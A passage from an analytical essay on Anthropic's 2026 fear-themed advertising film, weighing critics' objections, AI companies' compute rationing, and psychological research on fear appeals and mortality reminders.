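OpenAI did not officially explain the closures. 梁卡尔 thinks it wanted to save computing power for customers who pay more. That is plausible, but OpenAI may also have closed resold and shared accounts to enforce its rules. The article relies partly on social media posts and doesn't say how many accounts were closed. Still, OpenAI was itself restricting access by November, and it gave some of the customers it cut off less notice than Anthropic gave Pro subscribers about Fable 5.

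### Why both companies ration computing power

A subscriber pays the same each month however much they use a model, but every token uses computing power that the company has to pay for. Most people use little, and their fees help cover the costs of the few who use a lot. This stops working when a coding tool can run for hours by itself. One engineer quoted in the Huxiu article found that a $200 OpenAI subscription could yield about $10,000 worth of use at API prices. OpenAI's costs are presumably lower than that, but a heavy user could easily cost it more than $200.

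Newer models make the problem worse because they reason longer and use more tools on each task, and because people give better models harder work. A company can improve efficiency, as OpenAI said it was doing with Sol in July, but if demand still exceeds what its chips can handle, it has to charge more, cap use, or let the service slow down and fail.

Extra capacity is expensive and slow to build. In May Anthropic made a deal to use Colossus, the enormous data centre owned by Elon Musk's xAI. QOSHE's *Musk and Amodei Are Burying the Hatchet in Sam Altman’s Back* (2026) attributes the deal to the rapid growth of tools like Claude Code. Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion, or 58% of its revenue, on computing and infrastructure from July to September, including some on short-term capacity at premium prices. Its commitments to further purchases and leases, almost all for computing power and data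 centres, totalled about $895 billion, with payments running until 2045. OpenAI expected to spend about $278 billion more than it took in between 2026 and 2030.

The chips that run a model for users can also train the next one, so a company's shortage of capacity partly reflects its priorities. In June Anthropic said it could not yet promise to keep Fable 5 in its subscriptions, but nine days after Sol's general release it included the model in its Max plans. Willison wondered whether it would have to cut back on training to do so. The shortage was real, but competition from OpenAI evidently affected how Anthropic allocated its capacity.

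## Whether the film's use of fear was a mistake

Altman never explained why he found the film ridiculous, but other critics gave reasons. Some found the cemetery shot tasteless, and others thought that a company that builds AI should not use people's fear of AI to promote itself. Rob Bensinger, who has long worked to warn the public about AI, objected that putting the risks into an image campaign damages serious discussion of them. The technology commentator Brian Roemmele accused Anthropic of manipulating viewers by making them think about death.

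### The cemetery shot

Landymore quotes a viral X post that mocked Anthropic for raising the question of a dangerously powerful superintelligence by showing "300 American gravestones for half a second". Readers could take this as a complaint that the film disrespects the dead, or that half a second is a frivolous amount of time to spend on the possible end of humanity.

The graves may well be at Arlington, as the Ukrainian account of the film says, but nobody who made the film seems to have confirmed this. In *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, Fortune's news editor Gioino (2026) wrote only that the image resembled a national cemetery. STALKR, which found many of the photographs, doesn't name the place in its account of the work. The United States has more than 150 national cemeteries, many with the same straight rows of white headstones,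 and Arlington is a reasonable guess because it is the most famous. The objection applies whichever cemetery it is, because the veterans and family members buried there didn't agree to appear in an advertisement for a chatbot.

Landymore took the shot to mean that AI could kill everyone. It could also refer to war. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous killing, and soldiers' graves would suit a question about who can stop a machine. But viewers had half a second to work this out, and most had probably never heard of the dispute.

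The best defence of the shot of the graves is that photographers and film-makers have long used graves to show that a subject is serious, and that a film about people's fears would be dishonest if every picture were comfortable. STALKR describes some of the photographs as "outright provocative imagery" and says the selection was meant to raise questions in the viewer's mind. The shot was therefore deliberate rather than careless, but it could still be in bad taste. A veterans' charity can show military graves because they are its subject, whereas Anthropic had no such connection to these. The critics' point is fair but narrow, since Anthropic could have replaced this photograph without changing anything else in the film.

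### Selling AI with worry about AI

Landymore mainly objected to Anthropic's motive. He wrote that the company was "putting on its most concerned face" to persuade people that it was the good guy of the industry. Jeff Beer, who covers advertising, was gentler in Fast Company Middle East's *Advertising isn’t the answer to Anthropic’s hard questions*. He found the film's questions compelling and thought everybody should ask them. But he wrote that many people found them "a bit rich" from a company leading the way so quickly, and he quoted an Instagram commenter who called the gloom of the film's first half Claude's business model.

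Anthropic's behaviour makes the complaint easy to understand. In June it wrote in a blog post that the world would benefit from an option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI, and in the same month it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The computer scientist Cal Newport had raised this suspicion before the film, in a passage quoted in *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel*. He argued that if AI companies really believe they may cause a catastrophe, they should stop bringing it closer and use all their resources to make their competitors stop too. He thought any other response would be "monstrous". If they don't believe it, he argued, they must be talking about doom for some other reason, perhaps to make their technology look powerful before a share sale or to attract engineers who worry about such things.

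Anthropic has long answered that other companies will build powerful AI whatever it does, so it is better for a careful company to be among the leaders, where it can study the most capable models and influence the rules. A person can sincerely believe this, so Newport's two options are not the only ones. But the belief is convenient for a company that earns billions from its models, and it would justify almost any pace of development as long as a less careful competitor exists.

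One way to judge a company's sincerity is to look at what it gives up. Anthropic lost government business by refusing the Pentagon, and it held back Mythos when it could have sold it widely. But Beer pointed out that the fight with the government also strengthened Claude's image as the good guy of AI, so even the costly decisions had some marketing value. These decisions make it hard to believe that Anthropic's concern is purely an act, but they can't show that it had nothing to do with sales.

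The film may also have been aimed at investors. Case Western Reserve University's *Law's Anat Alon-Beck comments on Anthropic’s new ad* (2026) points to an Inc. article that presented the film as a possible pitch for Anthropic's share sale. Alon-Beck, a law professor, said Anthropic's unusual structure raised the question of who has the authority to decide when its public mission conflicts with shareholders' profits. The film doesn't answer that question.

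The suspicion that Anthropic uses fear as marketing returned in November, when the company listed on Nasdaq. *Nothing Can Stop Us, So Let's Work Harder* (Dougherty, 2026) called the listing the biggest stock sale in history and remarked on how many pages of the prospectus warned that AI could escape control. The prospectus is weak evidence for the suspicion, though, because American securities law requires companies to disclose significant risks, and a company that had talked about catastrophe for years would have invited lawsuits by leaving it out. The film is much better evidence, because no law required Anthropic to show a burning house on television.

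Ferri (2026), an Italian trade writer, agreed in *Claude vende i dubbi sull’intelligenza artificiale* that fear had become a brand strategy, but called it a brave choice for Anthropic to give up the industry's usual talk of all-powerful technology. Both descriptions can be true, since Anthropic was using fear to sell Claude while also telling viewers about dangers that it seems to believe in and that most advertisers would have hidden.

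### Whether advertising cheapens the warnings

Bensinger objected from the opposite direction. He was concerned about what happens to the subject of AI's dangers when a company makes it part of its image. He has worked for years on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop companies from building superintelligence, so he is not against frightening people about AI.

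The film could make other warnings about AI less credible. Many people already suspect that such warnings are a sales technique, and Altman had said as much about Mythos in April. Putting the same warnings in a commercial at a football match seems to confirm the suspicion. A scientist who later says something similar without being paid may then sound like part of the campaign.

MIRI launched a frightening film of its own in November, with the advertising agency Don't Panic. According to *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026), MIRI also planned to show it in cinemas and put up outdoor advertising in New York. MIRI has no chatbot to sell, and its campaign asks people to say no to superintelligence, so the film doesn't make Bensinger a hypocrite. But it does mean that his objection is stronger against a company advertising its own product than against emotional advertising about AI risk in general.

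There is little sign that the film did lasting harm to the wider debate. The AI Daily Brief's *AI Optimism vs AI Pessimism* (2026) said the film had "landed badly" but that the discussion of AI was improving that same week. Sixteen Nobel laureates and about 200 economists and AI researchers had just signed a statement warning that AI could transform the economy faster than the Industrial Revolution did. A sequel to the scenario *AI 2027* had described how the United States and China could coordinate a slowdown.

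Public attention to the risks then rose sharply in September. On the 9th, a researcher named Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction, and the chief executives' calls for a slowdown added to the interest (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). If the film had made people dismiss such warnings, the effect faded within two months. This doesn't refute Bensinger, since the response might have been even larger without the film. People may also have listened to Coxon because he was giving up his job and had nothing to sell, as Bensinger's argument would lead one to expect.

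### Thoughts of death

Roemmele's accusation of manipulation resembles an idea in psychology called terror management theory. According to this theory, people cope with knowing they will die by holding on to beliefs and groups that give their lives meaning. A reminder of death should therefore make them defend those beliefs more strongly and think better of people who share them.

In an experiment that Jeff Greenberg and colleagues published in 1994, American students wrote about either their own death or a neutral subject, then read one essay that praised the United States and another that criticised it. The students who had written about death favoured the writer of the patriotic essay more strongly. In 2010 Brian Burke and colleagues pooled 277 similar experiments and found an average correlation of 0.35 between reminders of death and the predicted reactions, a large effect for this kind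 of research.

*Many Labs 4* (Klein et al., 2022) later repeated the classic experiment at 17 laboratories with 1,550 participants and failed to reproduce the result. Some laboratories followed instructions prepared with advice from the original researchers, and the others designed their own versions. The effect did not appear in either group of laboratories. Across all the laboratories, the experimental and control groups differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

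Supporters of the theory argued that the project would have found an effect if it had included a different set of laboratories and participants. One failed replication also can't invalidate 277 experiments. But journals are more likely to publish positive results than negative ones, and small published studies tend to overestimate effects. A large study that was open to inspection and found almost no effect is a good reason to trust the older average less.

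Even if the theory were right, it would give Roemmele's argument little support. The students spent several minutes writing about their own deaths, while the film's viewers saw a photograph of graves for half a second. The theory also predicts that frightened people will cling to what they already believe. Few Americans in Anthropic's survey trusted AI companies, so a viewer who did this would probably trust Anthropic less afterward.

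Trying to manipulate people is wrong even if it fails, so experiments can't settle the moral part of the accusation. But Anthropic used fear openly. The burning house was obvious, people joked about the gravestones, and viewers knew they were watching an advertisement. Anthropic wanted to stir their emotions, as most advertisers do, and "manipulation" is too strong a word for that unless it applies to most advertising.

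### What the defenders had on their side

Plenty of people liked the film. TechRadar found YouTube comments that called it "profoundly beautiful" and "thought-provoking", and one person thought it was the greatest commercial they had ever seen. Others found it "pretty horrifying". One commenter thought "Keep thinking" was an odd slogan for a technology that tends to make people think less. Many Americans in Anthropic's survey also feared that AI would make people think less.

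People in advertising seem to have been kinder to the film than people on X. STALKR reports "widespread acclaim" and says the trade magazine Ad Age ranked it first among its top five creative campaigns. But STALKR helped make the film, so it has an interest in reporting praise. It also counts features in two trade publications as acclaim, although publications cover campaigns they don't admire. Even the Ad Age ranking is a judgment of how well Mother made the film, and is little evidence of whether the film helped Anthropic.

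Beer offered a more interesting defence, that AI companies were in a "Catch-22" because a cheerful advertisement would trivialise the serious issues and a solemn one would seem insincere. He is probably right that a cheerful film would also have drawn attacks. Anthropic's comic films drew an angry reply from Altman in February, although they won the industry's top prize in June.

This only shows that Anthropic could not have avoided all criticism. It could still have kept the fearful questions and left out the graves, or answered one of the questions with something it had already done. It could also have spent the money on something other than advertising, which is roughly what Beer recommended. He took up a proposal by the investor Mark Cuban that the heads of AI companies should tour the towns that data centres and job losses may affect, and offer help. Cuban thought it was too late to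 explain the benefits of AI there.

Beer argued that people's anger at the film was really about layoffs and data centres. One report he mentions found that employers had cited AI for 43% of American job cuts in May. Employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, so the true share could be much lower. But a worker who has read that figure is unlikely to react well to a commercial about what work will mean without jobs.

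### Does Amodei's argument support the film?

Amodei gave a similar explanation in August, in the statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. He blamed the public's hostility on old distrust and on the industry's failure to deliver its promised benefits, and did not think warnings were the main cause.

If he is right that warnings do not cause distrust, the ones in a short commercial cannot have done much damage, and critics such as Landymore mistook a symptom of distrust for its cause. That would also explain why Anthropic chose a film full of worries over the upbeat campaign that some people had recommended.

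But the same argument suggests that the film was a waste of money. If people will trust AI companies only when those companies deliver something, a film of questions cannot win their trust any better than a film of promises. The hopeful half is particularly awkward for Amodei, because one of its speakers says of AI, "Maybe it will cure some great things", and a month later Amodei called the claim that AI will cure cancer a cliché that most people find deceptive. The line is more honest than a promise, since the speaker only says "maybe" and is a member of the public rather than an executive, but it still appeals to the benefit that Amodei thought people had stopped believing in.

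So his argument is a reason to doubt that the film did harm, but also to doubt that it did any good. He might reply that the film was meant to invite questions and that the promised reports would win trust. In that case the film's success depends on the quality of those reports, and the promised account of the public's questions does not seem to have appeared yet.

Gioino disagreed with Amodei about the warnings. She argued that a company that keeps using the word "safety" makes people think of danger, and gave airlines as an example. By the 1930s, according to the historian Richard Popp, airlines had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work in their advertisements, because each might remind people of a crash. In the 1980s, Pan Am instead advertised its security during a wave of threats. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed one of its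 planes over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. An aviation security expert told Gioino that the disaster finally convinced the industry to drop the word "safe".

The Pan Am story is weaker evidence than Gioino wants it to be. A bomb ruined the airline's claim to be secure, but Pan Am would have been in terrible trouble even if it had never advertised security. The unwritten rules also don't show that silence made passengers trust airlines more. Regulators and a long record of safe flights could have built that trust.

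Her argument also assumes that the film created people's fears, but Anthropic's survey had found the same fears months before the film came out. The film may have reminded some viewers of a worry they had put aside, and it certainly connected the worry to Anthropic's name, which is a real harm to the company if few of them had heard of it. Gioino's stronger point is that different audiences hear such warnings differently. Engineers, investors and corporate buyers may take them as a sign of diligence, while the general public takes them as a sign of danger. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, so a film that put off ordinary viewers could still have been good for sales. In that case, a World Cup audience would have been an odd choice, although some football viewers also choose software for their companies.

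### When fear persuades

Psychologists have studied fear appeals, messages that try to persuade by showing a threat, for more than 70 years. According to most of their theories, fear works better when people are also told what to do about the threat.

An experiment from 1965 shows why. Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave Yale students booklets about tetanus, some more frightening than others, and urged them to get vaccinated. The more frightening booklets had more effect on what the students said they intended to do. But when the researchers checked who had gone for the injection, the level of fear had made little difference. About 28% of the students whose booklets included a campus map with the health centre marked and suggestions for fitting a visit into the day went, compared with 3% of those whose booklets didn't.

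In 1992, Kim Witte developed this idea into a fuller theory, the extended parallel process model. A person who sees a frightening message first judges how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. They ignore the message if the threat seems small. Otherwise, they judge whether the suggested action would work and whether they could carry it out. People who think they can do something useful try to control the danger, and the rest try to control their fear by looking away, denying the problem or deciding that somebody is trying to manipulate them.

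The film conveys the threat well but gives viewers little they can do about it. The fire and graveyard make the threat serious, and one speaker makes it personal by asking what work would mean if AI took almost all the jobs. The film doesn't answer its question of who will hit the brakes, and it only directs viewers to a website where they can send in questions. That is easy to do, but viewers are unlikely to believe it would stop a dangerous AI or save their jobs.

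Anthropic comes closest to suggesting something bigger on its website, where it says it builds Claude so that people and organisations can answer their own hard questions. A viewer could reasonably conclude that they should use Claude. Somebody who believes Anthropic is more careful than its competitors might even see paying for Claude as a way to make AI safer, by rewarding the careful company. But this reasoning takes several steps that the film never explains, and Anthropic would want viewers to use Claude anyway.

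Anthropic had some better material. Its announcement listed work on safeguards against misuse, research into how its models behave and what goes on inside them, free access for scientists, and a fellowship that sends early-career Claude users to work with nonprofits. Viewers can't do most of these things themselves, but a worried viewer would at least have learned that somebody was working on the problem. The film's second half offers hopes instead, which don't remedy the fears, because a person who may lose a job is in no less danger if AI also helps doctors diagnose illnesses sooner.

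rcc found a similar gap in MIRI's film. An emotional appeal, rcc argued, should lead from something bad to an action that would prevent it. MIRI's film made people feel bad about human extinction and then asked them to oppose superintelligence, without explaining how one could lead to the other. Another commenter thought this was fine, because plenty of people already distrust AI companies and know the idea that AI could kill everyone. MIRI did at least ask for something that would reduce the danger if enough people did it, and Anthropic didn't.

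### How much the missing action matters

The largest review of the experiments is more favourable to Anthropic than the theory is. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 participants. Each study compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a less frightening one or none, and measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour. On average, the frightening message moved people towards its recommendation by 0.29 standard deviations. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who saw the frightening message would be closer to the recommendation about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

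Messages that told people how to deal with the threat had an average effect of 0.43, and messages that didn't had an effect of 0.21. Leaving out that advice therefore roughly halves the effect but doesn't reverse it. Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for conditions in which fear appeals backfire and found none. This is evidence against the claim that a frightening advertisement without a remedy is bound to turn people against its message.

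Other researchers are less sure that fear works without a remedy. Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues (2013) reviewed only experiments that varied both the threat and the advice, and that measured behaviour rather than intentions. A greater threat changed behaviour only when people also had a good way to respond. This finding is closer to Witte's theory and the tetanus experiment, but it rests on much less data because very few studies qualified.

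Neither review applies very well to the film. Most of the experiments were about health, with recommendations such as stopping smoking or having a medical test, and the message usually came from somebody with no stake in the threat. In these studies, a fear appeal succeeds when people accept its recommendation, but Anthropic wanted viewers to think well of Anthropic. A frightening film about AI could easily succeed by the experiments' measure, by persuading people that AI is dangerous, while making them like AI companies less.

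Participants in experiments also usually see the whole message. The AI Daily Brief guessed that most viewers would stop watching in the first few seconds, before the hopeful half. It had no viewing figures, and people waiting for a football match to resume may sit through a commercial they would skip online. But if it was right about people who saw the film on their phones, many of them saw only the part about fire, surveillance and death, with Anthropic's name attached.

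Research on two-sided messages, which mention arguments against the speaker's own position, may fit the film better. Daniel O'Keefe pooled this research in 1999 and found that messages that raised an objection and answered it were slightly more persuasive than messages that ignored it, while those that left it unanswered were generally slightly less persuasive. In advertisements, however, leaving the objection unanswered did not reduce persuasion, and it made the advertiser more believable. This gives some support to the viewers who found the film candid. But the drawbacks that advertisers admit in such studies are mostly minor, such as a limited choice of colours, so the finding may not apply to a company that raises the possibility that its product will kill people.

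Taken together, the experiments give Anthropic more reason to regret leaving out an answer than to regret using fear.

### Nobody has published a test of the film

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an advertising test of the film or a poll comparing trust in Anthropic before and after it. Anthropic or Mother may have tested it privately, as companies often do before buying expensive television time.

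General polls about AI show that Anthropic was advertising to a suspicious public, but they don't measure the film's effect, because none of them separates people who saw it from people who didn't. Gioino cites a Gallup survey in which nearly half of adults under 30 said that AI does more harm than good, a sharp rise from the year before. In the same survey, trust in businesses' use of AI fell after two years of gains. In a Pew survey, most Americans thought AI was advancing too fast, and a Quinnipiac poll found that more than three-quarters trust AI only sometimes or rarely.

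Anthropic could repeat its survey of 52,000 Americans, but the survey would probably miss the film's effect. If one American in ten saw the film and trust among them fell by five percentage points, a very bad result for an advertisement, trust in the whole country would fall by half a point. That is smaller than the survey's margin of error, which is 0.6 points in each round and larger for the difference between two rounds. The survey also asked about AI companies as a group.

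Too much else happened between the first survey and the end of 2026 to isolate the film's effect on public opinion. The government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models, Coxon resigned, the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown, and Anthropic sold shares to the public. Any of these could easily have changed more minds than the commercial did. Anthropic's sales don't isolate the film's effect either, because they also depended on new models, prices and competition from OpenAI.

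A proper test would be simple and fairly cheap. A polling company could show the film to a random half of its participants and an unrelated advertisement to the other half, then ask everyone how much they trust Anthropic and whether they would try Claude. About 800 people would give a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, roughly the size that Tannenbaum and colleagues found for fear appeals without advice. A third group could watch the film without the cemetery, and a fourth could watch a version that ended with something Anthropic had done, to test the criticism that the film lacks an answer. The polling company could repeat the questions a few weeks later, since a first reaction may fade.

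Online comments are a poor substitute for this. People who feel strongly are much more likely to comment than those who are indifferent, and one person can comment many times. A clever insult spreads because it is funny, and people who share it may not have seen the film. The YouTube comments also included the requests for more access to Fable, which had nothing to do with the film.

Comments also don't show what their writers thought before seeing the film. Somebody who already hated AI companies and called the film dystopian has not changed their mind, and neither has a fan of Claude who called it beautiful. Impressions of the overall reaction can also shift easily. TechRadar described people as "widely" blasting the film in its headline but called the reactions mixed in the article itself. The comments show what people objected to, but not how many viewers agreed or whether the film changed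 anyone's trust in Anthropic.
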